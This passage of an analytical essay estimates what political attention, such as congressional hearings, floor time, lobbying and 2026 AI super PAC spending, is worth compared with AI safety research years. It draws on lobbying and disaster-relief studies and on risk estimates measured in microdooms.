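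That 3 is in the Speaker's own units of satisfaction and can't be converted to dollars. An AI safety group in the committees' position would get its slot by weakening its bill, perhaps from licensing for AI developers to a duty to report incidents. If the stronger bill cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the weaker one by 0.6, the group would have given up 0.4 points of risk reduction for the slot, and no financial accounts would record the loss.

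Čopič and Katz prove that the Speaker can always do at least as well with this kind of competition as when slots go to committees regardless of content. They also show that having fewer slots can help or hurt her. If the committees want the opposite of what she wants, scarcity can protect the status quo, and she gains from losing a slot. Losing one hurts her if everybody agrees on where policy should go. The price of a slot can therefore be negative, which can't happen in the example with bills A, B and C, largely because Čopič and Katz assume that the Speaker must fill every slot. Real Speakers can leave time unused, and Čopič and Katz acknowledge that this option would give their Speaker much more power.

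A dollar price for an agenda slot makes some sense when the bill itself divides money. In a later version, *Auctioning off the Agenda* (Čopič and Katz, 2012), proposers compete to get a vote on their division of a budget, and they can offer the agenda-setter a share. Her share is larger when a majority costs less to win over. A hearing or a bill on loss of control has no budget to divide in that way.

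### Storms, school shootings and the Olympics

The best evidence that attention to one thing crowds out attention to another comes from disaster relief. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively but didn't mention the storm, and its victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. The US ambassador declared it a disaster, and its victims got relief.

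Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The American relief office responded to about a fifth of them, and network news covered about a tenth. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would exaggerate the effect of coverage, because worse disasters get more coverage and relief. So they used the Olympics and news pressure, which affect coverage but have nothing to do with how bad a disaster is. They define news pressure as the number of minutes the evening news gives to its top three segments, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

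An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure made a disaster 4 percentage points less likely to get coverage and 3 points less likely to get relief. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 points less likely to get coverage and 6 points less likely to get relief. It had the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day only if it killed three times as many people.

Coverage raised the chance of relief by an estimated 68 percentage points for marginal disasters, those that the networks cover only when little else is happening. The average effect over all disasters is probably at most 16 points, since many would get relief without coverage and many others wouldn't get it even with coverage. The 68-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25. Using only the Olympics gives 110 points, which is impossible because a probability can't rise by more than 100, and using only news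 pressure gives 74.

A busy news day could also distract officials directly, without any change in coverage of the disaster. To test this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of each year with the heaviest news. The estimate stayed about the same size but became much less certain. The link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong when they dropped the four summer Games that had caused political disputes. The study is fairly convincing evidence of crowding out, though the exact size of the effect is not well established.

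The type of disaster affects coverage far more than the timing does. According to the paper's introduction, 40,000 people must die in a drought for every one in a volcanic disaster to give the two the same chance of coverage. The detailed results give close to that ratio for food shortages (38,920 to 1) but only 2,395 to 1 for droughts, which is still very large. Slow disasters attract little television coverage for the number of deaths they cause, and a gradual loss of control over AI systems might also attract little.

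These results allow a rough estimate of what a big story displaces. If a wave of alarm about AI added 2.4 minutes to news pressure for 40 days, about 16 natural disasters would occur in that time at the average rate in the data. If each one's chance of relief fell by 3 percentage points, the expected number receiving relief would fall by about half a disaster. This applies an old estimate to a world where network news matters much less, and disaster declarations are quick decisions by ambassadors, quite unlike legislation. But it does show that attention to AI can reduce the relief that earthquake victims receive.

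### The hearing that the committee doesn't hold

The example hearing on loss of control takes up attention worth as much as the hearing the committee would otherwise have held. Suppose the chair has room for three more hearings this session and, on her own scale, values one on chip exports at 10, one on children's safety online at 8 and one on data centres' electricity use at 6. A hearing on loss of control gets a slot only if she values it above 6, and it then displaces the hearing on data centres.

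The price may be close to zero when the committee isn't busy. Committees can meet at the same time, so hearing slots are probably less scarce than floor time. A spare morning is like the empty fifth day in the example with indivisible bills. Members' time may be a tighter limit than the calendar.

Her scale of 10, 8 and 6 predicts which hearings will happen, but it doesn't show a funder whether the hearing on loss of control is worth having. For that, the funder needs to put its own value on the displaced hearing, which can be completely different from her score.

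The example assumed that the hearing raises the chance of a provision on loss of control by 0.5 percentage points and changes nothing else. When the calendar is full, though, it displaces another hearing. If the displaced hearing is about data centres and has no bearing on the provision, the gain is still 0.5 points. If it is about protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and would have raised the chance by 0.2 points, the net gain is 0.3 points. If it would have promoted a plan to override state AI laws, and so lowered the chance by 0.1 points, the net gain is 0.6 points. The chair might value each of the three displaced hearings at 6.

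A funder who cares about people generally should also count the good the displaced hearing would have done them, even if it had nothing to do with AI. Cotton and Dellis (2015) show in a theoretical model that lobbying can lead a policymaker to put less important issues with active lobbies ahead of issues that matter more to constituents, and can crowd out the policymaker's own efforts to learn about more promising reforms. Safety advocates presumably think their issue is more important than the ones it displaces, but most lobbyists think the same about theirs.

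This cost belongs on the governance side of the comparison with alignment research. Research has displacement costs too, but a funder pays most of them, because a researcher's salary has to match what other employers would pay for the same work. An advocacy group pays nothing when its hearing displaces one on veterans' hospitals. If loss of control of AI is anywhere near as dangerous as advocates believe, the omitted cost is probably small next to the benefit. But it could decide whether a hearing with little chance of changing anything is worth seeking.

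### When an incident opens a window

The value of an AI bill to a leader can change overnight. Suppose the new three-day bill facing the leader with five days is about loss of control. In normal times it is worth 9 to her, and passing it would displace legislation worth 12, so she leaves it out. Then an AI system causes a serious accident, voters demand action, and the same bill is worth 21. She passes both it and bill A, for a total of 33. If she now lost a day, she would have to cut half of A, so the price of a day has risen from 2 to 6.

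A crisis therefore raises the price of agenda space and makes it easier for safety advocates to get. Before the accident, they would have had to persuade the leader to raise her valuation of the bill from 9 to above 12. Afterward, they may only need to have a draft ready. A price averaged over several years would be wrong in both periods.

How much a bill displaces also depends on how much floor time is left. In September 2026, alarm about AI spread through Congress, and AI risk received some of the strongest attention it has ever had in Washington. The House had only four working days left before the election. With four days instead of five, the same three-day bill would displace 22 − 6 = 16 instead of 12. A bill with a value of 21 would still pass, but one with a value of 15 would pass with five days and fail with four.

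Windows can also be very short. In the disaster data, the networks typically aired their first story within days, and 85% of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day. Eisensee and Strömberg did find some evidence against fatigue, since a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. A second AI accident soon after the first might likewise get more attention, although natural disasters are a loose guide to AI accidents.

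Short windows of political attention make any exchange rate between money and attention less reliable, because money takes time to turn into work. If drafting a good bill takes a year and the window after an incident lasts six weeks, a grant made on the day of the incident comes too late. Work done beforehand may go unused for years and then matter a great deal, so its value depends on how likely an incident is and whether the work will still be relevant when one happens.

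### What firms give to the people who set agendas

Interest groups can't buy floor time, but they give money to the people who control it, and those donations might be used to estimate its price in dollars. Fouirnaies (2017), in *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?*, collected more than 45,000 records of state legislators' sessions between 1988 and 2012. He compared what firms and industry groups gave the same legislator before and after he or she became a party leader or committee chair, adjusting for trends among colleagues in the same chamber.

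The average legislator received 1.34% of all industry donations in their chamber. Becoming a committee chair raised a legislator's share by 0.17 percentage points, and becoming a party leader raised it by 0.87 points. Presiding officers, such as Speakers, gained 1.75 points, and more where the rules gave them more power. When a legislator became chair of the committee responsible for an industry, their share of that industry's donations rose by 0.94 points.

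Suppose industries give $10 million to members of a state chamber over a session. At these shares, a new chair would gain $17,000. If she holds 20 hearings and the donors want nothing else from her, they pay $850 a hearing. That is less than 3% of the $30,000 cost of staff time for the example hearing, and about a three-thousandth of the $2.6 million lobbying-cost equivalent. Congress attracts far more money than a state chamber, but even a hundred times as much would raise the price to only $85,000.

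The donors certainly want other things from a chair, such as keeping bills off the agenda, so $850 is too high as a price for hearings alone. It may also be too low, because many states cap donations. Fouirnaies found that when states relaxed their limits, leaders and chairs gained more than other legislators, which suggests that the caps had been holding the price down. This is a bad sign for the method, because a change in donation law can change the price of a hearing without changing the hearing itself.

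The price also depends on who is paying. Insurance and pharmaceutical companies, which states regulate heavily, increased their donations sharply when a legislator became a leader or chair, while defence companies hardly changed theirs. The donations reflect each industry's stake in state policy rather than a single market price. People who would die in an AI catastrophe don't donate as an industry, so the price doesn't reflect their stake. What groups pay to change a particular bill's chances may be better evidence, but it gives a price for the bill rather than for the time it takes up.

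Awad (2025), in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, questions whether donations reveal the value of access at all. A group that wants to change minds gains little from meeting a politician who already agrees with it, however large its donation. Yet researchers often assume that access is worth more when the politician is powerful and already agrees with the donor.

Donations may still be useful for comparing agenda-setters with each other. Fouirnaies found large gains in donations for Speakers and for chairs of the committees that control procedure and taxes, but no significant gain for chairs of agriculture or education committees. By his figures, a Speaker gains about ten times as much as an average chair. That ratio is a rough starting point for weighting a Speaker's hour against a chair's, at least as companies that want something from both would value them.

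## Pricing attention by its effect on legislation

Lawmakers take meetings and donations for many reasons, but a provision either becomes law or it doesn't. Effect equivalence for laws uses that outcome as the common measure. A piece of political attention is worth whatever sum of money would change a provision's chance of passing by the same amount. Let $P(s)$ be the chance when supporters spend $s$ on lobbying. If some attention raises the chance by $\Delta$, its value $m$ is the solution to

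$$P(s+m) - P(s) = \Delta.$$

The example hearing on loss of control raises the chance of a provision from 4% to 4.5%, so $\Delta$ is 0.5 percentage points. A hearing that changed no votes would be worth nothing by this method but $2.6 million by the lobbying-cost equivalent. $P$ is hard to estimate because lobbyists choose which measures to work on and nobody sees what would have happened without them.

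### Lobbying on 538 energy policies

The most detailed estimate comes from Kang (2015), *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, which covers the 2007–2008 Congress. Kang tracked individual provisions across bills, because provisions often reappear in other bills after their original bill fails. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, first appeared in an energy bill that failed, and Congress later passed it in the 2008 bailout of the financial industry. Using software that compares the wording of bill sections, Kang identified 538 separate energy policies, of which 45 (8.4%) became law.

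Comparing the policies that firms lobbied on with the rest would be misleading. None of the 78 policies that the big energy groups ignored became law, but firms probably ignored them because they had no chance of passing. Disclosures also don't show how much a firm spent on each policy. Kang therefore modelled lobbying as a game between four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Each decides whether to lobby on a policy and then spends until the last dollar brings in a dollar of expected benefit. Kang chose the parameters that best reproduced which policies each coalition lobbied on, which ones passed, and each coalition's total spending. The estimates therefore depend on the coalitions spending sensibly. If they wasted money, the model would overstate either the effect of lobbying or the value of the policies.

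Lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points on average, and when both sides lobbied, about 20% of the direct effects cancelled out. A group lobbying alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points. Lobbying still returned 137% to 152% on average, because an average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition. The coal coalition, for example, spent $291,588 on an average policy it lobbied on, and an average policy was worth $802 million to it. Raising such a policy's chance of passing by 0.09 points would be worth $722,000, a return within the 137% to 152% range.

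At $3 million for 1.2 points, the example hearing would be worth

$$\frac{0.5}{1.2} \times \$3{,}000{,}000 = \$1.25 \text{ million}$$

in the dollars of the time. That is roughly $1.9 million now, or six researcher-years, which is close to the lowest of the lobbying-cost equivalents.

But that calculation misuses the study. The 1.2 points are what an opponent gets for $3 million when the policy would otherwise be certain to pass. A supporter who spends $3 million on a policy that would otherwise have no chance gains only 0.05 points. Returns also fall steeply, so the effect can't be scaled in proportion to spending. A supporter gains 0.005 points from the first $1,000, 0.017 from $66,000 and 0.05 from $3 million, so ten times the effect takes 3,000 times the money.

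With one group on each side, Kang's formula is

$$p = \frac{\pi + b_f s_f^{\gamma}}{1 + b_f s_f^{\gamma} + b_a s_a^{\gamma}},$$

where $\pi$ is the chance without lobbying, $s_f$ and $s_a$ are the dollars spent for and against, and $\gamma$ is about 0.29. The coefficient for opponents, $b_a$, is about 24 times the one for supporters, $b_f$. What $3 million achieves then depends on the starting chance.

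| Chance without lobbying | $3 million in support | $3 million in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.05 points | 0 |
| 4% | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50% | +0.02 | −0.60 |
| 100% | 0 | −1.19 |

Opponents have a big advantage once a policy has a real chance. At 4%, where the example starts, the two sides are about equal.

Solving the formula for a rise from 4% to 4.5% gives a price of about $10 billion, roughly twice what all organisations spent on federal lobbying in 2025. That price is unrealistic, since the whole energy sector spent $608 million on lobbying in the two years Kang studied, but it does raise doubts about the invented half-point rise. The largest effect Kang estimated for all the lobbying on any single policy was 0.4 points. Crediting one hearing with more than that would require a reason to think hearings work much better than lobbying.

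The size of the effect depends somewhat on Kang's choices. Using whole bills instead of provisions gives an average of 0.14 points, and merging related policies into 146 groups gives 0.33. With a different formula, the average is 0.04 points and the difference between supporters and opponents disappears. The small size of the effect is therefore a more robust finding than the opponents' advantage.

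### The climate bill that failed

Lobbying had a much larger effect on the Waxman–Markey bill, according to *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019). The bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending at the time.

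To estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose, the two economists used a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the United States would adopt such a policy. When the odds rose, some companies' share prices rose and others' fell. The economists used the size of these movements to measure each company's stake, so they didn't have to trust its public statements. Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. The economists then fitted a model of a lobbying contest to the data, and it implied that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than those expecting gains.

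*Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the research institute where Rode works, estimates that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Firms expected to gain from the bill outspent those expected to lose, so the drop came from the losers' greater effect per dollar. Multiplying the 13-point drop by the estimated $467 billion in climate damage that the bill would have prevented gives a social cost of about $60 billion.

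Dividing $700 million by 13 gives $54 million per point, or $27 million for the half point in the example. Neither side could have bought points at that price, because the $700 million includes both sides' spending and the 13 points are what remained after the effects of that spending partly cancelled out. An opponent could have moved the bill for less, and supporters might have needed far more.

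An estimate of this kind is also hard to check against a single bill, which could fail whether its chance of passing was 42% or 55%. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other common explanations for the bill's failure: Senator Ted Kennedy's death cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing. The data also don't show why the losers did better. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, that those companies might have been better at organising, gathering information or lobbying on related issues.

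The gap between 13 points and 0.05 is smaller than it looks. Suppose each side of the climate fight had spent $350 million and the bill had started with a 55% chance of passing. Kang's formula gives a fall of 2.4 points if each side is a single group, and 10 points if each side is ten groups spending $35 million apiece. It gives ten groups more influence than one group spending the same total, and nobody has tested whether this holds at such sums. Still, the formula suggests that a huge fight over a bill with even odds can change its chance of passing by several points, while ordinary lobbying on an obscure tax credit has almost no effect.

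### Why the richer side wins only half the time

For the book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists chose 98 lobbying issues at random, interviewed the main advocates and followed each issue for four years. The side with more lobbyists, more campaign donations and a bigger budget won only half the time, according to Endeavors, a magazine from the University of North Carolina. Policy hadn't changed at all on about six issues in ten after four years.

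Money can still be useful. If both parties to every lawsuit hired equally good lawyers, the better-paid lawyer would win about half the time, but a party that dismissed its lawyer would still be worse off. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, attribute the lobbying result largely to sides that mix rich and poor groups. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied more than 2,000 policy questions and found that what the most powerful groups wanted did matter. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) presents both findings.

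The book reports that the side with more high-level government officials actively working for it won 78% of the time. Some of those officials probably joined because they expected to win, so the figure doesn't measure how much an official's support adds. The relationship is still much stronger than any the book reports for money, which suggests that converting a minister's or committee chair's active support into lobbying dollars would usually undervalue it.

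### A contest between two sides

If rivals' money partly cancels out, the value of a dollar depends on what the other side spends. The simplest way to model this goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. Let $x$ be a side's own spending and $y$ its opponents'. Its chance of success is its share of the total:

$$p = \frac{x}{x+y}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = \frac{y}{(x+y)^2}.$$

The expression on the right is the marginal gain. Its derivative with respect to $y$ is $(x-y)/(x+y)^3$, which is positive when $y$ is smaller than $x$ and negative when it is larger. Extra opposition raises the value of a side's next dollar until the two sides spend equally, then lowers it. The next dollar adds little when a side is nearly unopposed, because the side has almost won already, or when its opponents vastly outspend it, because the side can hardly affect the result.

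Suppose safety advocates spend $1 million.

| Opponents spend | Chance of success | Marginal gain per $1 million | Actual gain from a second $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 25 points | 16.7 points |
| $10 million | 9.1% | 8.3 points | 7.6 points |
| $130 million | 0.76% | 0.76 points | 0.75 points |

The $130 million is about what lobbying firms earned from AI-related work in 2025, though not all of that work opposed safety rules. Under the $1/x$ rule for neglectedness, the advocates' next dollar is worth the same in all three rows, because they spend $1 million in each. In the contest, it is worth 11 times as much when opponents spend $10 million as when they spend $130 million.

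The two rules also differ on how quickly returns diminish. If the advocates facing $130 million increased their spending to $5 million, the value of their next dollar would fall by 80% under the $1/x$ rule but by only 6% under the contest rule, from 0.76 to 0.71 points per million. A small side facing a rich industry can absorb a lot of money before returns diminish much, but each dollar does little. A funder who considered only how few people work on AI advocacy would correctly expect room for more money but overlook its small effect.

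The simple model is clearly wrong for legislation in implying that a single dollar guarantees victory when there are no opponents. Only 8.4% of the energy policies that drew lobbying from supporters alone became law. Doing nothing is the default in Congress, so advocates have to overcome inaction even when nobody lobbies against them. The starting chance $\pi$ in Kang's formula allows for this.

For the example hearing, a 4% chance means that opponents spend 24 times as much as the advocates. Raising the chance to 4.5% then requires the advocates to spend 13% more, or an extra $131,000 if they already spend $1 million. The estimates for the same half-point increase now differ greatly.

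| Basis | Price of 0.5 points, dollars of the time | Researcher-years at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Simple contest, advocates spending $1 million | $131,000 | 0.4 |
| Straight line through Kang's 1.2 points | $1.25 million | 6 |
| Waxman–Markey, all spending per point | $27 million | 125 |
| Kang's formula from a 4% chance | about $10 billion | about 50,000 |

Most of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from how quickly returns diminish under each formula. An analyst could get a particular answer by choosing the formula, so any price of this kind needs to be stated with its formula and starting chance.

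### When attention makes things worse

The table treats opponents' spending as fixed, but attention can provoke them. If opponents add $r$ dollars for every dollar the advocates add, the marginal gain becomes

$$\frac{y - r x}{(x+y)^2}.$$

When advocates spend $1 million and their opponents spend $10 million, each extra million from the advocates raises their chance of success at a rate of 8.3 percentage points. That rate falls to 7.4 if opponents add one dollar for each extra dollar the advocates spend. It falls to zero if they add ten dollars, and if they add more, the extra spending reduces the chance of success. When the two sides spend equal amounts, the extra spending does harm if opponents add more than one dollar for each dollar.

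Spending by one side seems to bring in money for the other. Public First Action, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against the AI industry's election spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Fundraisers have reasons to describe their donors that way, but the industry's spending was still very useful to them. Spending by safety advocates can presumably provoke the industry in the same way.

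Attention can also turn an issue into one party's cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and has 55, with 35 from a party that holds 52 seats and 20 from the other party. A dramatic hearing then ties the bill to the larger party. All 52 of that party's senators now support the bill, but 18 of its 20 supporters in the other party drop out. Support falls to 54, and the larger party has no more votes to add. Counting speeches, cosponsors or committed members in the larger party would make the hearing look like a great success.

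A third possibility is that Congress passes something weaker or harmful. Suppose the provision is worth 100 to the advocates, so a 4% chance of it is worth 4. If the hearing raises the chance to 4.5% but also draws industry lobbyists who weaken the provision until it is worth 80, the expected value falls to 3.6. The hearing could also raise the chance of a different law. Leading the Future, the largest election-spending network backed by the AI industry, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. If the hearing makes such a law 0.3 percentage points more likely, and the advocates value it at −200, the expected loss of 0.6 exceeds the gain of 0.5 from a better chance of passing the full-strength provision.

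Effect equivalence can in principle account for these harms, because $\Delta$ can be negative, but only if the estimate covers the whole range of laws a hearing might lead to, not just the provision its organisers intend.

### Loud issues and quiet ones

People who want publicity for AI risk can point to research on who wins when voters aren't watching. Lerner's *Informational Lobbying* (2020) summarises a 1986 model by Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger in which a legislator's vote is more expensive for interest groups when voters back home oppose what the groups want. Interest groups therefore have the most influence where voters are divided, ignorant or indifferent. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study of 98 issues, argue that business tends to get its way when it is unopposed or when its opponents can't afford to contest every issue. On this view, public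 alarm helps the side without money, because an issue that stays in technical committees is left to the companies that can afford to attend them.

Safety groups lobby too, so they can also benefit when an issue gets little attention. Lerner concluded with 65% confidence that lobbying in general works better on issues that aren't salient, and with 70% confidence that a dollar spent against a proposal has more effect than a dollar spent for it. One of Baumgartner's 98 issues was a law to protect hospital workers from needle injuries, which passed both chambers with no votes against it. A rule that AI companies report serious incidents might pass in the same way if few people noticed it, but publicity would lead the industry to oppose it.

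There is little evidence that publicity itself changes policy. Across the 98 issues, salience had almost no correlation with whether policy changed, at 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four. Four very prominent issues ended in major change, but three were presidential initiatives, and the president's involvement may explain both the attention and the change.

Whether publicity helps a proposal probably depends on whether its opponents already know about it. A modest technical provision may do best with little publicity. Licensing for frontier AI developers threatens the business of companies that already have lobbyists in Washington, so keeping quiet would hide it only from voters.

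### The 2026 midterm elections

In 2026 the AI industry tried to influence politics publicly and on a large scale, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By September, AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to affiliated super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which stipulated that its donations to an affiliated nonprofit not go towards elections.

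*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two AI super PAC networks spent a final total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That would pay for 244 researcher-years. Most of the money went into primaries, on which the networks had spent $50.7 million by late October, according to federal records cited in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

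The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores finished second. Counts of the spending range from $21.3 million in Sledge's analysis to $27 million in Rogelberg (2026), a report in Fortune.

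Under the simple contest model, spending $15 million against $8.1 million gives a 65% chance of winning. A loss at those odds is unsurprising, and one race can't test the model. It is less clear what the money was meant to change. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and rebuked both camps in his victory speech. If Lasher and Bores would vote the same way on AI, the combined $23 million had almost no effect on legislation through that seat.

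Leading the Future may have cared more about deterring other legislators from sponsoring AI bills. The attack may have backfired as a deterrent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI. But nobody has counted the legislators who quietly decided against writing a bill.

In November, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in close races also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million.

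These losses don't show that the money was harmful. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) names anger over data centres as a factor in key races, so many of the losing Republicans would have lost anyway. Both the industry's network and the safety network backed Republicans hurt by the same Democratic wave. It is also hard to know what voters were reacting to, because the advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

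The networks' wins are no better as evidence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would have won without help. The AI super PACs were modeled on those of the cryptocurrency industry, whose main network, Fairshake, announced that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. That 92% success rate mostly reflects how many safe seats it picked. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its $154.5 million went to losers.

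A funder pricing an election by its effect on a law would have to multiply two uncertain numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that Public First's $15 million raised Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that having him in Congress instead of Lasher would have raised the chance of a provision on loss of control by 0.1 points. The expected gain was 0.02 points. At that rate, the half point from the example hearing would cost $375 million. The cost would be far lower if Bores had become the provision's leading sponsor, and infinite if Lasher would have done just as much.

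Even so, the AI companies acted as though highly visible spending had stopped working. By late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Fortune (2026) called AI and crypto money a "lightning rod" in the March primaries in Illinois. Advocates with little money may find it most useful to have an opponent whose support embarrasses candidates.

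### From energy bills to AI bills

Kang warned against applying the energy results to other issues or other Congresses, although the model predicted energy lobbying and legislation reasonably well in the next two Congresses. Kang also didn't model environmental groups, the lobbyists most like AI safety advocates, as players. These groups spent $35.2 million on lobbying in those two years, about 6% of what the energy sector spent, and the model included any influence they had in each policy's starting chance of enactment. The estimates therefore describe companies with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and provide little evidence of what a nonprofit achieves per dollar.

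Kang also took the list of 538 policies as given, so the results leave out lobbying that gets an idea into a bill or keeps it out of every bill. That is a serious gap for AI, because much of what safety advocates want isn't yet in any bill that could pass, and a hearing on loss of control would have most of its effect at that early stage. Its effect could be much larger than 0.05 points, or it could be zero.

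A bill to license frontier AI developers would probably resemble Waxman–Markey more than an energy tax credit, because a few large companies would expect heavy losses while the public benefit would be spread thinly. If so, the finding that losers lobby more effectively is bad news for the bill's supporters. Meng and Rode suggest giving some of the expected losers valuable concessions, in their case free emission permits, so that they lobby less. An AI bill might offer companies that meet its safety rules some protection from lawsuits, though this would weaken the law. But the sides in AI are less settled than they were in energy. Anthropic backs a network that campaigns for regulation, and it is hard to tell which AI companies a bill would hurt until it is written.

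Energy policy did have one thing in common with what many people expect of AI, in that legislation followed a disaster. Of the 493 policies that failed in 2007–2008, only two became law in the next four years. Both aimed to prevent oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. Only opponents had lobbied on them in 2007–2008.

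## Comparing both kinds of work by the risk they remove

Advocates for AI laws and researchers who look for hidden goals in AI models both hope to make an AI catastrophe less likely. A funder who shares that hope can compare them by how much risk each removes per dollar or per year of work. The chance of a law passing wouldn't work as a common measure, because the researchers aren't trying to pass laws.

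A single project removes very little of the total risk, so people who make these estimates often count in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Microdooms measure absolute changes in risk, so lowering the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10% averts 100,000 of them, and so does lowering it from 70% to 60%.

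With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving that many lives through them would cost about $40 million. This figure makes almost any work on AI risk look like a bargain, but it doesn't affect the comparison between alignment research and governance, because it applies equally to both.

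People using this unit need to agree on how long the danger lasts. Suppose work done now cuts the risk from 10% to 9%. If the danger then ends, the work averts 10,000 microdooms. If the world instead faces a 10% risk in each of ten decades, and the work helps only in the first, the total risk falls from 65.1% to 64.7%, or about 3,900 microdooms.

### Two estimates for one exchange rate

The example hearing raises the chance of a provision on loss of control by 0.5 percentage points, and the provision would cut the risk by 1 point:

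$$0.005 \times 0.01 = 0.00005 = 50 \text{ microdooms}.$$

To convert this into researcher-years, somebody has to estimate how many microdooms a researcher-year averts. If the estimate is $m$, the hearing is worth $50/m$ researcher-years.

| Microdooms averted by one researcher-year | The hearing in researcher-years | In dollars, at $324,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $16.2 million |
| 10 | 5 | $1.6 million |
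| 100 | 0.5 | $162,000 |

The hearing is the same in all three rows. An error in either estimate throws off the exchange rate by the same factor, so if each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the rate could be a hundred times too high or too low.

### What a researcher-year removes

An early online post on microdooms offered three simple models of a career in AI safety, and warned that they were extremely naive. One assumes logarithmic returns, with 350 people in the field and a 20-point fall in risk if the field grew to an ideal size of 100,000. The next career then averts about

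$$\frac{0.2}{350 \times \ln 100{,}000} \approx 50 \text{ microdooms},$$

or 49 in the post's own version. The result depends heavily on the headcount. It falls to 16 with McAleese's 1,100 people and to 4 with 4,400. The formula also gives the first 316 people credit for half of everything that 100,000 would achieve, which is hard to believe of a field that small.

The linear model in the same post assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, which gives 10 microdooms averted per career. The last model assumes that the 350 already cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them produce 90% of that reduction. The median person then averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286, which is more than someone at the 90th percentile averts. But the mean over the whole field is a poor estimate of what the next hire would add.

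A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania made a much more sceptical estimate in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026). The student assumed that each doubling of all the research ever done cuts the risk by 5% of its current level, and that a new graduate would have 3.6 working years before AGI arrives. The student counted only 30% of the graduate's work as additional, because someone else might have taken the job. The result was stated in dollars donated to global health charities. Dividing it by the assumed cost per life and number of lives at stake gives about 0.04 microdooms per career.

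That estimate used a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, which the student attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its actual figure, from 2022, was 25%. The student left the post unchanged to show what sceptical assumptions imply. Substituting 25% makes the estimate 33 times larger.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) uses inputs for the whole field. In its median case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5 percentage points, or 2 microdooms per researcher-year. In its low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1 percentage point, or 0.0005 microdooms per researcher-year.

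To put the estimates side by side, the table spreads the careers in the early post over ten years, which is an assumption.

| Estimate | Microdooms per researcher-year | The hearing in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Early post, mean of a very unequal field | 29 | 1.7 |
| Early post, logarithmic, 350 people | 4.9 | 10 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, median case | 2 | 25 |
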